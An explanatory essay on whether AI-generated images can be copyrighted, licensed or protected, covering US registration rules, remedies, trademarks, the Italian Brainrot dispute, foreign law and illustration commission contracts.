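However, even a casual photographer determines what the picture looks like by choosing where and when to point the camera. Two people who made the same choices with the same camera would get almost the same photograph, while the prompt for an owl pitcher gave twelve different pictures. Writing "soft light" or "Renaissance" in a prompt narrows the range of possible pictures, but the system still determines which one it produces.

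The government relies heavily on randomness, perhaps too heavily. Some generators let the user fix the random starting point, so that the same prompt gives the same picture every time. A user who did this would still not have chosen the colour of the owl's eyes. The source of the details nobody asked for matters more than whether they are random. The model supplies them in a generated picture, whereas in a photograph they come from the scene in front of the camera.

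A photographer's copyright does not cover details that the photographer merely found. The government cites a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his back outside a church. The court held that the copyright covered only what the photographer had contributed, such as the framing, and not the pose, the clothes or the church. So even if the judge fully accepted Allen's comparison with photography, Allen might get a copyright only in his own choices, not in the whole picture, which is what he asked the Office for. That narrower copyright would probably still stop people from selling exact copies of his picture, which is what he complains about.

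The comparison also depends on which generator someone used. Allen says he used version 2 of Midjourney in 2022. The government says that he could only accept or reject each complete picture, and that nothing in the record shows his first 623 prompts affecting how Midjourney handled the last one. This is slightly overstated, because the government's own brief describes a "variations" feature that took a picture the user had chosen and produced four more with a similar style and composition. Allen used this feature, so he could steer the software a little by choosing which pictures to vary.

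In a footnote, the government sets aside models released since early 2025 that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. If someone tells such a model to turn the sitter's head, make the dress red and change nothing else, and gets exactly that, they are doing something close to what the photographer did when he posed Oscar Wilde and chose his costume. The camera comparison looks weak for Allen's picture but much stronger for the way many people now work, so a ruling about his picture may not settle much about theirs.

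### What applicants must disclose

Someone who registers an AI-assisted picture must tell the Copyright Office about any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and exclude it from the claim with a disclaimer. The rule long predates image generators. A publisher who registers a new edition of a public-domain novel must exclude the novel and claim only the new introduction and illustrations. By 1909, the Office was already asking applicants to identify new material on its forms.

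A disclaimer can be very short. The applicant states what the author created and what the claim excludes, and the Office does not ask for a list of tools or the proportion of the picture that each produced. The applicant gives up no rights, because nobody had copyright in the excluded material. But the disclaimer has a practical drawback that the government doesn't mention, since potential copiers can see from the public record that part of the picture is free to use.

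An applicant who leaves the AI parts out of the application risks losing the benefits of registration:

- The Office may refuse the application if it finds out in time, as it did with Allen's.
- It may cancel a certificate that it has already issued. Kashtanova got off lightly, because the replacement kept the original effective date.
- A court may disregard the certificate if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse. The government cites a New Mexico case in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's contribution. An honest mistake is different. The Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that not knowing the facts or the law can excuse an error.

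The person doesn't lose the copyright in their own contribution, because copyright doesn't depend on registration. But a certificate issued in time makes a lawsuit much easier, because the court presumes that the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are true unless the other side disproves them.

The Office depends heavily on applicants to tell the truth. It found out that *Zarya of the Dawn* and *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* involved AI because both were in the news, and Allen told the court that examiners often cannot tell whether an artist used AI. An unknown illustrator who doesn't mention using AI would probably get a certificate. Trouble is more likely later, if the illustrator sues someone whose lawyers ask to see the working files.

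Honest applicants have a reasonable chance of registration. The government told the Colorado court that the Copyright Office has granted thousands of registrations for works created using AI, but the only figure it cited was the "hundreds" in the January 2025 report. Neither number shows how many were pictures.

### An example with four layers

Suppose an illustrator draws a woman holding a lantern, uploads the sketch to an image generator and gets back a painted version. She then repaints the woman's face by hand in an editing program and adds a title in letters she drew herself.

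She owns the copyright in the sketch from the moment she draws it. In the finished picture, she can claim only the parts of the sketch that are still visible, such as the outline of the figure and the way the woman holds the lantern. If the generator kept those, her position is like Kashtanova's with *Rose Enigma*. If it moved the figure and redrew everything, her position is closer to Sahni's, and she can claim little or nothing in the finished picture.

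Nobody owns the copyright in what the generator added, including the colours, the texture of the coat and the dark street behind the woman, unless these were already in the sketch. This is true even if the artist's prompt asked for a dark street, because the Copyright Office currently treats that request as an idea, which the system then turned into an image.

She can claim the repainted face if she made real creative choices, such as giving the woman a different expression. Removing a stray mark from the cheek would not be enough. If she had instead marked the face and prompted the generator for a new one, the new face would also be AI output, and she would have to argue, as Keirsey did, that she had selected and arranged the parts creatively. One replaced face would be much weaker evidence of that than his 35 edits.

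Her lettering may get less protection than she expects, because US copyright does not cover titles, other short phrases or ordinary lettering. If she drew vines and birds growing out of the letters, she could claim the vines and birds. If she replaced the title with a poem she wrote, the poem would be protected as text. She could also try to claim the overall arrangement of picture and words, but with only one picture and one title, the claim would be weak.

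She could describe her contribution on the application as an original drawing, a repainted face and decorative lettering, and exclude "artwork generated by artificial intelligence". She should keep the sketch, the generator's untouched output and the finished file, because comparing the three shows what she did. She could also register the sketch separately, since it contains no AI material for her to disclaim and nobody could argue about which lines were hers.

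## Can anyone copy a purely AI-generated image, and what can its maker do about it?

Under US copyright law, anyone who finds a purely AI-generated image online may print, change and sell it without asking or paying anyone, or crediting whoever generated it. The maker has no copyright to enforce, and the other protections that law firms suggest mostly cover something narrower than the image itself.

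Copying such a picture still carries some risk. The copier often cannot tell whether a person drew part of it, and copyright law has no general exception for honest mistakes. If the picture resembles a film studio's character, the studio can sue both the copier and the person who generated it.

### What the maker cannot do without copyright

A copyright owner can ask a federal court to order a copier to stop. Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, the owner can also claim actual losses, plus any of the copier's profits not already counted in those losses. Alternatively, the owner can ask for statutory damages, which the court sets without proof of loss.

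Section 504(c) currently sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if the copier had no reason to know they were infringing. Because the award is for each work copied, a rival who prints 10,000 copies of one poster owes a single award.

Statutory damages matter a lot for pictures, because the loss from one copied picture is usually small and hard to prove. The court can also order the copier to pay the owner's legal fees. But the owner can get neither unless they registered the work before the copying began or within three months of first publishing it.

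The maker of a purely AI-generated image has none of these remedies. The Copyright Office will refuse to register the image, and a court that knows how it was made should reject an infringement claim. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Office that can award up to $30,000, would not help either, because it requires an application for registration and a valid copyright.

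State law is unlikely to give the maker the protection that copyright doesn't. In 1964, the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not use its unfair competition law to stop Sears from selling a close copy of another company's lamp once the lamp's patents had turned out to be invalid. A state could require labels to prevent confusion about who made the lamp, but it could not forbid the copying. A maker who sued under state law merely because someone had copied an AI picture would probably lose too.

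### Takedown notices and false claims

Most people who find a copy of their picture online send the website a takedown notice rather than sue. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that promptly removes material after a valid notice is generally protected from liability for what its users posted, so platforms tend to remove material before checking whether the claim is sound.

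The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are acting for the owner of the infringed right. A purely AI-generated picture has no such owner, so nobody can truthfully make that declaration about it.

A false takedown notice can still keep a picture offline for a while. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless the original sender has filed a lawsuit, which a maker without copyright can't realistically do. But two or three weeks without a listing is expensive for a shop in December, and some sellers won't send a counter-notice because they are frightened or don't know that they can.

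Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice must pay the damages it causes, including the other side's legal costs. In 2015, a federal court in California ordered a man to pay about $25,000, nearly all of it lawyers' fees, for a false notice against a student journalist's blog. The Claims Board can also hear such complaints, so a victim may not need to sue in federal court.

The word "knowingly" protects people who are merely wrong. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *Lenz v. Universal* that the test is what the sender actually believed. Someone who sincerely thinks that a prompt made them an author is probably safe, especially while Allen's case is undecided. That belief would be much harder to claim after a refusal from the Copyright Office, or after telling customers that a machine had made the picture by itself.

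Making a false statement in a registration application can also be a crime, with a maximum fine of $2,500. The same maximum applies to fraudulently putting a copyright notice on a work. Suing on the false claim and losing is a bigger danger than the fine, because the court can order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, which could easily exceed what the picture had earned.

### A poster and its copy

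Suppose a shop generates a picture of a lighthouse in a storm from a single prompt and sells it as a $30 poster, making $20 on each copy after printing and postage. A rival downloads the picture from the shop's website and sells 400 copies at $20, making $12 on each, or $4,800 in total. The shop estimates that 150 of those customers would otherwise have bought its poster, which puts its lost profit at $3,000.

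The shop cannot recover any money from the rival or make it stop. It can lower its price, design a new poster, or copy the rival's purely AI-generated posters, though copying helps little if the rival only sells other people's pictures.

If the shop's owner had drawn the lighthouse by hand and registered the drawing within three months of putting the poster on sale, a court could order the rival to stop and to destroy its remaining stock. The owner could claim her $3,000 loss, plus the rival's $3,000 profit on the 250 copies that did not displace her own sales. She could not also claim the $1,800 the rival made on the other 150 copies, because her lost profit already covers those sales.

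That makes $6,000, which would not pay for much of a federal lawsuit. She would probably ask for statutory damages and her legal costs instead. The rival took the file straight from her website, so she could argue that the copying was wilful, which would raise the maximum to $150,000. A court would be very unlikely to award close to that over a profit of $4,800, but the rival's lawyer would have to mention the possibility, and many rivals would then settle. She could also try the Claims Board, which can award up to $15,000 for a work registered in time, although the rival could refuse to take part.

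The difference between the two shops is much smaller if the artist registered her drawing only after the rival started copying it. She could still claim the $6,000, but not statutory damages or legal costs, so a lawsuit might cost her more than it brought in. Many illustrators never register their work, and in court they are not much better protected than the seller of an AI poster. They can still send a truthful takedown notice, which is free and often enough.

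Suppose the shop keeps the AI lighthouse, but the owner adds a border of gulls and ropes that she drew and a short poem that she wrote. She registers the border and the poem and disclaims the lighthouse. If the rival copies the whole poster, she can sue over the parts she made, but the rival may show that customers paid mainly for the lighthouse. If the court attributed a quarter of the sales to her border and poem, her $6,000 would shrink to $1,500. The statutory range would not shrink, so she could still ask for an award between $750 and $30,000, though the court could choose a low figure because her contribution was small.

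The rival can avoid all this by cropping out the border and the poem and selling only the lighthouse. It could copy the lighthouse from the shop's own poster. The owner could make the human part harder to remove by drawing a figure in front of the lighthouse, but the rival could ask an image generator to paint over the figure and fill the gap. How well the human part protects her depends mostly on what customers want. If they buy the poster for the poem, a copy without it is little threat.

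### Secrecy and design patents

Reed Smith suggested that companies consider trade secret protection, design patents and contracts for images without human authorship. A contract can bind only the people who agree to it, so it wouldn't stop a stranger who finds the picture elsewhere from copying it.

Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because other people don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not require an author, so a games company could use it against an employee who leaked AI-generated character designs before the game came out. Once the company publishes the designs, they are no longer secret, so trade secret law can't protect an image like a poster in a shop window. The prompts and the working method can stay secret for longer, but a rival can copy the published picture without them.

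A design patent looks more promising because its owner can stop others from making or selling products with the same appearance, even if they created the design independently. It lasts 15 years from the date of grant, and the owner can claim all of an infringer's profit from the product. It covers the ornamental appearance of a manufactured article, such as a toy or a lamp, but not a picture on its own. It is therefore more useful to a company that sells plastic figures of an AI-designed monster than to a poster shop. In the United States, the company must normally apply within a year of first showing the design to the public.

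Reed Smith lists design patents among the options for outputs that "lack human authorship", but a patent requires a human inventor. Schneider describes November 2025 guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office that only a natural person can be an inventor, however large a part AI played. That person must have conceived the invention, meaning they formed the idea of it in their own mind. Design patents come under the same statute. Someone who typed "a friendly swamp monster" and accepted the result would have trouble claiming that they conceived its appearance. They would also have to name an inventor in the application, and falsely naming themselves could make the patent unenforceable.

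A designer who worked out the monster's shape and used AI to render it could probably apply for a design patent. But that designer may well have copyright in a sketch already, so design patents are most available to people who have less need of them. Examination can also take a year or more, by which time a fashionable character may have stopped selling.

### Trademarks

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies the business a product comes from. US trademark rights come from using the sign to sell something, so it does not matter whether a person or a machine designed it. A café that generates its logo with AI can stop a competing café from using a confusingly similar one, even though nobody has copyright in the image.

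The protection doesn't stop someone from copying the same drawing in ways that confuse nobody, though. For most posters and illustrations, the picture is the product itself rather than a sign of who made it. If the lighthouse shop prints its name in the corner, the rival can sell copies of the picture once it removes the name.

The shop might object that the rival is passing off the shop's picture as its own. The Supreme Court largely closed off that argument in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had edited a public-domain television series about the Second World War and sold it as its own product without crediting Fox. The Court ruled that the "origin" of goods in trademark law means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever created the content. Otherwise, it said, trademark law would become "a species of mutant copyright law" that never expired.

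Characters are harder to classify because they can be both product and brand. Mickey Mouse's earliest films are now in the public domain, but Disney still uses Mickey as a trademark, so people who reuse the films must avoid suggesting that Disney made or approved their version. Disney spent decades teaching customers to connect Mickey with the company. One of the main questions in a lawsuit over some AI-generated memes is whether a character can become a trademark without that history, when strangers have spread it online for free.

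### The dispute over "Italian Brainrot"

"Italian Brainrot" is a cast of AI-generated characters with mock-Italian names that became very popular with children in early 2025. They include a coffee cup in a tutu and a cow with the planet Saturn for a body. One of the most famous is Tung Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden figure with a face, human limbs and a baseball bat. He appears in *Steal a Brainrot*, a game on the platform Roblox in which players collect the characters and steal them from one another.

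According to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026), a French startup called Mementum Lab asked the game's makers to negotiate a licence for him, and they refused. In November 2025 Spyder Games, a company owned by the game's creator, sued Mementum in California and asked the court to rule that the claimed rights did not exist. Suing first is sensible for a company accused of copying if it would rather settle the question than wait for a claim.

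Mementum says it represents Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, the young Indonesian who generated the character and calls himself Noxa online. According to court records, he made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts. GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur* (2026) quotes several of the prompts, beginning with "draw a pentungan sahur with a face and legs". Later ones mention a neighbourhood watch post and "a single human leg". The character is really a kentongan, a wooden drum that Indonesians strike during Ramadan to wake people for sahur, the meal before the day's fast. "Tung tung tung" is the sound of the drum.

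Steven Stein, a lawyer for Mementum, told NPR that a picture he drew in 30 seconds could have copyright, so the short time should not matter. He is right about the time, but someone who draws for 30 seconds decides where every line goes, whereas the prompts that GamesBeat quotes ask for a face and legs without describing them. Stein also says that Noxa experimented, selected and refined. The Copyright Office would probably still refuse registration, as it did for Allen's far longer process.

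Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is more optimistic about the character's chances because the law requires very little originality. He is right about that requirement, but whether any originality in the picture came from Noxa is a harder question. Noxa may have a better claim to things outside the picture, such as a story he wrote about the character, than to the character's appearance. The drum and the custom behind it belong to a tradition that anyone can use, and copyright does not cover a short name.

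Mementum has moved the dispute away from copyright. On 24 April 2026 it countersued Spyder over trademarks, while asserting that the characters contain protectable human-made elements. On 10 June it promised not to sue Spyder for copyright infringement over specified uses of the characters, and asked the judge to dismiss the copyright dispute, saying this left nothing to decide. Stein said Mementum believed it had a US copyright but had chosen not to fight over it. Aaron Moss, a lawyer for Spyder, told GamesBeat that Mementum did not want a ruling that would "essentially neuter their business".

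Moss's explanation is plausible, because a ruling that seven prompts create no copyright would weaken Mementum's position with every other company it asks for a licence, while a promise to one opponent would harm it much less. The promise may not end the copyright dispute, however. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that such a promise could end a case, but Nike's promise was very broad and covered the other company's existing shoes, near copies of them, and its customers. If Mementum's list of specified uses leaves out something Spyder plans to do, Spyder can argue that the dispute is still alive. Stein himself has mentioned reports of a film deal for the game.

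The trademark claim also has problems. Law360's *AI 'Brainrot' Fight Tests Copyright, TM Reach Of Viral Memes* raises the question of whether a character can serve as a trademark if it went viral before anyone used it as a brand. Mementum points to its deal with Epic Games, which released an official Tung Tung Tung Sahur costume in its game *Fortnite* in early April 2026. GamesBeat's *Who owns brainrot?* calls the deal an acknowledgement of Mementum's claim, but Epic may have signed because a deal cost less than a dispute, and its opinion does not bind a court. The costume also cannot show that players connected the character with Mementum when Spyder's game, *Steal a Brainrot*, first used him, because that game came out the year before.

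Moss also argues that Mementum engaged in naked licensing, which means letting others use a trademark without controlling the quality of what they sell. Trademark owners must control that quality because customers rely on the mark as a sign of consistency. Moss says Mementum approved games that were already using the character and accepted them as they were. If the court agrees, Mementum could lose whatever trademark it had.

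McKenna thinks people misuse trademark law when they use it to avoid the hard questions in copyright. The *Dastar* decision supports him, at least where Mementum's real complaint is that Spyder copied a picture. Mementum would have a better case if it could show that players believed the game was an official product. Even then, Rose Kautz, a lawyer interviewed by GamesBeat, says that US courts in trademark cases order defendants to stop more often than they award money.

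On 21 July the judge allowed both sides to amend their claims. A hearing on which claims could continue was due on 23 September. It is unclear what the judge decided, but *This weird legal case could change how we think of copyright forever* (May, 2026) still treated the dispute as open on 18 October. Stein says *Steal a Brainrot* earns more than eight figures a month, so either side can probably afford to continue.

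The case could still end without a ruling on whether Noxa has a US copyright, because the judge could accept Mementum's promise and hear only the trademark claims. Spyder would then be safe from copyright claims over the uses the promise covers, but a smaller developer who wanted to use the character still wouldn't know whether US copyright protects it.

### Copyright in other countries

Stein also told GamesBeat that Mementum has "a full suite of rights abroad". Since each country applies its own copyright law, losing in California would not stop Mementum from suing over copies sold elsewhere. But foreign copyright would not help the lighthouse shop against an American rival with American customers.

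An Italian court has since set back Mementum's foreign strategy. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 a judge in Genoa refused to grant an urgent order against a line of Italian Brainrot trading cards, figures, sticker albums and magazines. The published order blanks out the companies' names, but the claimants were a French rights company and two creators, one in Indonesia and one in Brazil, which fits Mementum and Noxa.

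The claimants' main evidence was a reconstruction of the ChatGPT session behind the leading character. It showed seven prompts over about 14 minutes, including one whose result the creator threw away. The judge thought the session might have some value as circumstantial evidence but did not show authorship. An unsigned list of characters did not help either. The claimants had to pay about €8,059 towards the other side's legal fees.

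Italy had changed its copyright law a year earlier. Cascio (2025) explains that the new law expressly requires human intellect, but allows copyright in works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. Stein had cited this change and a July 2026 French culture ministry report as evidence that Europe was moving towards protection. He said the report used Brainrot characters as an example of substantial human authorship. The Italian law does allow protection for AI-assisted works, but it did not strengthen the claimants' evidence.

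The judge's emphasis on 15 minutes makes more sense as a comment on how few decisions the evidence revealed than as a claim that quick work deserves no copyright. Coraggio (2026) concluded in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* that creators must also be able to prove their authorship. A reconstruction made after the dispute began is a weak substitute for the original session, sketches and dated versions.

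The Genoa order is not a final judgment. The claimants also alleged unfair competition but saved that argument for a full trial. Such a claim could succeed even if the copyright claim fails.

British law offers more to someone who cannot prove any creative input. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works, which it defines as works with no human author, while US law leaves them unprotected. Section 9(3) treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, instead of the author's life plus 70 years.

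No court has applied section 9(3) to a modern image generator, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI, art and global approaches to copyright law*. The law firm suggests that the person who made the arrangements might typically be the programmer. The best-known British decision on the point, *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), partly supports this. The judge credited the images generated during a computer game to the game's designer instead of the player, whose input was not artistic. A company that runs an image generator could argue that its users are like players, but the comparison is not very close, because a player is only trying to win, while someone who writes a prompt is trying to get a picture.

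The lighthouse shop would face another obstacle in Britain, because copyright in artistic works also requires originality. British courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a picture with no human author could pass that test. Parliament wrote section 9(3) when the test was more about skill and labour. A judge would have to reconcile the section with the current test, or the section would protect almost nothing.

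Parliament may repeal section 9(3) before a court decides the question. In December 2024 the British government began a consultation whose options included abolishing protection for computer-generated works. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper wrote after the Thaler denial that the government had signalled no immediate reform. A business can therefore cite the section in a letter to someone in Britain who copies its image, but it would be unwise to build a product that depends on it.

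Chinese courts have enforced copyright in AI images, though for small sums. In the 2023 Beijing case, a man used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger put it beside a poem without permission and without his watermark. The court ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70). The man's choices of prompts and settings persuaded the court, but the US Copyright Office treats much the same kinds of choices as insufficient for copyright.

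The Changshu case concerned a picture of a giant half-heart balloon beside a river, which its maker had generated with Midjourney and then edited. A company used the picture online and also built a real half-heart. The court awarded 10,000 yuan for the copied picture but allowed the physical version because it used only the idea. In another case, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the person who generated them could not show how their choices had shaped the result. A Chinese maker who keeps good records therefore has a real chance of stopping someone from copying a prompted picture, but a rival may still be free to make what it shows.

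## What can be licensed or sold when an image has no copyright?

A copyright licence is permission to do something that only the copyright owner could otherwise do, such as printing a picture on a calendar. An assignment makes the buyer the new owner of the copyright. A purely AI-generated image has no US copyright to license or assign, so the buyer could print it without asking. The seller can still charge for making the picture to order and for promising not to supply it to a competitor.

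### What a licence or assignment transfers

Under the Copyright Act, an assignment or an exclusive licence is valid only if the owner or the owner's agent signs a written record of it. A non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to give other people the same permission, can be oral. An exclusive licensee can sue a copier over the rights it holds, but a non-exclusive licensee can't.

The word "exclusive" in a contract is not enough to give a company the right to sue over copying. The Art Newspaper (2023) reported that an agency, Creative Photographers, sued an artist over prints and mixed-media works derived from a photographer's work. The judge dismissed the suit because the photographer had made the agency his exclusive agent, which did not necessarily make it his exclusive licensee. The judge gave the agency two weeks to rewrite its complaint. A company that buys an "exclusive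 licence" to a purely AI-generated image is worse off than the agency, because there is no copyright owner it can ask to sue instead.

Sellers can't transfer rights they don't have, even when copyright exists. IP Update describes an October 2026 decision by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, about an article by the psychotherapist Frederick Perls. The Center for Gestalt Development had exclusive rights to publish a collection of his unpublished manuscripts, but two other people published the article first. The court ruled against the Center, holding that copyright in a collection gives no rights in the individual pieces and that a later assignment was subject to an existing irrevocable oral licence.

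Likewise, someone who buys the copyright in the arrangement of an AI-generated comic can't use it to stop others from reusing a single picture.

### What a seller can still offer

Suppose a hotel asks the lighthouse shop for an AI-generated picture of the local coast that no other hotel has. The shop can charge for the time it spends prompting, choosing and preparing the file, and it can sell framed prints. It can also promise to keep the picture secret until the hotel opens and never to supply it to anyone else. If the shop then sells the file to a rival, the hotel can claim damages.

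The shop may be able to collect royalties even after others start copying the picture. In *Aronson v. Quick Point Pencil* (1979), a company had agreed to pay an inventor 5% of its sales of a keyholder, or 2.5% if she had no patent within five years. She never got one, and competitors copied the keyholder freely. The Supreme Court held that the company still had to pay because the deal had given it the chance to be first to market. The case concerned patents, but a seller of AI images could make a similar argument.

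A seller takes a risk by describing the deal as a sale of "full copyright" or "exclusive rights". A buyer who pays for copyright and gets none may be able to recover the money, and a seller who knew the image had no copyright could face a fraud claim.

The shop also can't safely promise that nobody else will ever have a similar picture. It controls what it delivers, but a stranger could type a similar prompt into the same generator and get something close.

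### Why a contract does not bind strangers

Copyright is a right against everyone, while a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. Judge Frank Easterbrook explained the difference in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another Seventh Circuit case. ProCD sold telephone listings on a disc, and its licence barred buyers of the consumer version from using them commercially. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The court assumed the listings had no copyright but still enforced the licence against him because he had accepted it. Easterbrook added that someone who found the disc in the street would not be bound by the licence.

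Anyone who sees a published picture can copy it from the first day. A guest who photographs the hotel's picture and sells posters of it has made no promise to the hotel or the shop. The hotel could try to make every guest agree not to copy the picture, but that agreement would not bind a guest's friends who saw the photograph online. The contract is more useful before the hotel opens, because a rival who pays an employee to leak the file could be liable for inducing the employee to break a promise.

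Reed Smith suggests "limited license terms" for images that have no copyright, and these terms can restrict a buyer. But federal copyright law may override them even if the buyer agreed to them, because contract law is state law, and Section 301 of the Copyright Act prevents states from enforcing rights equivalent to copyright in the kinds of work the Act covers.

Section 301 probably applies to a picture without an author, though a seller might argue that such a picture is not a "work of authorship". The House committee that reported the Copyright Act explained in 1976 that states could not protect a work of a kind listed in the Act merely because it was too unoriginal for copyright or had entered the public domain. A court would probably treat a picture without an author the same way.

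Appeals courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent to a copyright claim. Easterbrook thought a claim based on a private agreement usually is not, because the agreement affects only the parties. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a stricter view in 2022 in a case about Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, but its terms barred visitors from copying them commercially, and it accused Google of doing so. The court held that this claim was equivalent to a copyright claim, so Genius could not bring it under state law.

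The order in the Genius case is not binding precedent, and it concerned website terms that applied to every visitor. A contract negotiated between a shop and a hotel is less like a right against the whole world, so it has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

A promise to pay is safer for the seller than a promise not to copy. If the hotel agrees to print only 500 posters and prints 5,000, a New York court might treat the shop's complaint as a copyright claim and reject it. If the hotel instead agrees to pay $1 per poster and prints 5,000, the shop can sue for the $5,000 as an unpaid debt. In 2012 the Second Circuit allowed a similar claim by people who said a television network had implicitly promised to pay for their idea for a series.

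### What "you own the output" means

Under many image generators' terms, users own what they make. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), for example, gives users ownership of their images "to the fullest extent possible under applicable law". In the US, that ownership does not include copyright in a purely AI-generated image, because the law does not recognize any.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover its consumer services, transfer the company's rights in the output, "if any", to the user. The user owns the output only "as between you and OpenAI", so the terms don't settle whether the user has rights against anyone else. Adobe (2026) tells its business customers that they own the output, but also that intellectual property rights may not protect it. Both statements can be true because Adobe can give up its own claim to an image even if customers have no right to stop others from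 copying it.

In the 2024 version of its general terms, Google promised only that it would not claim ownership of original content that its services generated. Google (2026) brought in a new version on 30 July.

These clauses still have some value because they make it hard for the company to demand payment later for a successful picture. They could also matter abroad. If a British court decided that the company behind a generator had made the "necessary arrangements" for a picture, the company would own the British copyright, and wording like OpenAI's should transfer it to the user.

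Midjourney places conditions on users' ownership of their images. Companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue, and their employees, must subscribe to the Pro or Mega plan to own the images they create. If a user enlarges someone else's image, it still belongs to the original creator. Midjourney also takes a permanent licence to reproduce users' images and to let others do so.

By default, anyone on Midjourney can see and remix a user's pictures. The more expensive plans include a "stealth" setting, but Midjourney promises only its best efforts to keep those images unpublished, and the setting doesn't hide pictures made in a shared chatroom. Midjourney forbids users to repost one another's creations without permission, but that rule doesn't bind people outside the service.

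### A commission contract, clause by clause

Suppose a publisher pays an illustrator $2,500 for the cover of a fantasy novel. The illustrator generates it from one prompt, changes nothing and does not mention AI. Whether this breaks the contract depends on the wording of each clause.

The ownership clause in an illustrator's contract with a publisher may state that the illustrator "assigns all rights, if any" in the picture. If the picture has no copyright, the publisher gets none, but the illustrator has not broken the clause, because it covers only rights that exist. If the clause instead states that the illustrator "owns and assigns the copyright", that statement is false, and the illustrator is in breach on delivery.

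Many publishers also call the cover a work made for hire. A freelance artist's work qualifies only if it falls into certain categories, which include illustrations for another author's book, and both sides sign a written agreement. The label can't help here, because no human creator has a copyright for the client to receive. Lawyers often add an assignment as a back-up, but that transfers no copyright either.

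The illustrator is in most trouble over a warranty of originality. If the contract describes the picture as "the Artist's own original work", the illustrator has broken the warranty, and not knowing the law is generally no defence. A bare promise that the picture is "original" is easier to dispute, because the illustrator could claim that it meant only that the picture was new and not copied. A publisher that cares about the difference should have the contract state that a person created the picture.

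The publisher can remove most of the doubt with a clause that bans generative AI or requires the illustrator to declare it, though a ban does not help the publisher detect AI use. The clause should also define AI, since an artist might honestly not think of a tool that tidies a background as generative.

In November 2026, Tor, a publisher of fantasy and science fiction, withdrew the cover of the novel *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* and promised a new one. The authors, who write together as Ilona Andrews, had noticed readers' doubts about the cover and asked for proof that a person had made it. Tor concluded that the artwork involved generative AI without the publisher's or the authors' knowledge. Ilona (2026) explains in *Generative AI on This Crown’s Cover* that the authors' contract had a no-AI clause, as did Tor's contracts with artists.

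On those facts, the artist probably broke the contract with Tor, and Tor may have broken its contract with the authors even though it had been deceived. Because Tor had commissioned the cover, the authors apparently had no contract with the artist. They would have had to claim against Tor, which could then have claimed against the artist. None of them has announced a lawsuit. Tor accepted responsibility for the failure of its review process, and Ilona asked readers not to attack the artist.

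The artist had supplied a sketch that looked like any other cover sketch. Two artists commenting on Instagram helped expose the problem. The authors now plan to ask for project files for all the art they commission. These files are harder to fake than a sketch because they can show a picture developing layer by layer, though a dishonest artist could presumably fake them too.

A no-AI clause in an illustrator's contract also doesn't cover images that the publisher gets elsewhere. Publishers Weekly's *Tor Books Imprint Bramble Criticized for Use of AI Generated Art* (2024) reports that Tor's in-house designer had used a stock image on the cover of Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise* in 2022. Tor said it had not known that the image might be AI-generated. A publisher that wants no AI on its covers needs the same promise from its stock libraries, which may not give it.

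Lying about how a picture was made can count as fraud even if the contract has no AI clause. An illustrator who stayed silent is harder to punish if they promised nothing about authorship. They may still have broken the generator's terms, because OpenAI forbids users to present output as human-made when it wasn't, and Midjourney forbids them to intentionally mislead recipients about an image's nature or source. The publisher probably can't enforce either rule, and Midjourney's terms expressly give outsiders no benefits unless otherwise stated.

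Exclusivity clauses can cause a less obvious breach. The illustrator can keep a promise not to sell the cover to anyone else, but many contracts also state that nobody else has any rights in the picture. An illustrator who used Midjourney has already granted Midjourney a permanent licence, and other users may have remixed the picture if it was in a public setting. The *Gestalt* decision suggests that if a human made parts of an AI-assisted cover, the publisher could receive the copyright in those parts, subject to Midjourney's earlier licence.

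Clauses on use and credit may also fail to protect an image's maker against a company that did not sign the contract. In *A Public Apology to Becka Moon*, Ilona Andrews describes commissioning a map from Moon in November 2023, before selling the series to Tor. The contract with Moon covered where the map could appear and asked for a copyright credit. Tor later paid another artist to redraw and simplify the map for print, and the book credited only the second artist. An artist who drew such a map and kept the copyright could rely on copyright as well as the contract. If the map had been purely AI-generated, its maker would have had only the contract, which Tor had not signed.

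The last clause is usually an indemnity, in which the illustrator promises to cover the publisher's losses if someone else sues over the picture. If the publisher withdraws a cover because of AI and nobody has sued, the indemnity would not normally pay for a replacement, and the publisher would have to claim ordinary damages for breach of contract. If it has already paid for the first cover, then spends $3,000 on a new one and destroys $1,200 worth of printed jackets, its loss is $4,200. Many contracts cap the illustrator's liability at the fee, which would reduce the claim to $2,500.

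If someone sues, the indemnity may be worth little to the publisher because few freelance illustrators could pay for a federal copyright case. An illustrator who used Midjourney has promised to cover the publisher's losses and, under Midjourney's terms, Midjourney's too.

### An image without copyright can still infringe

A picture with no copyright of its own can still infringe someone else's. The owner of the older work must prove that someone copied it and that the result is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects.

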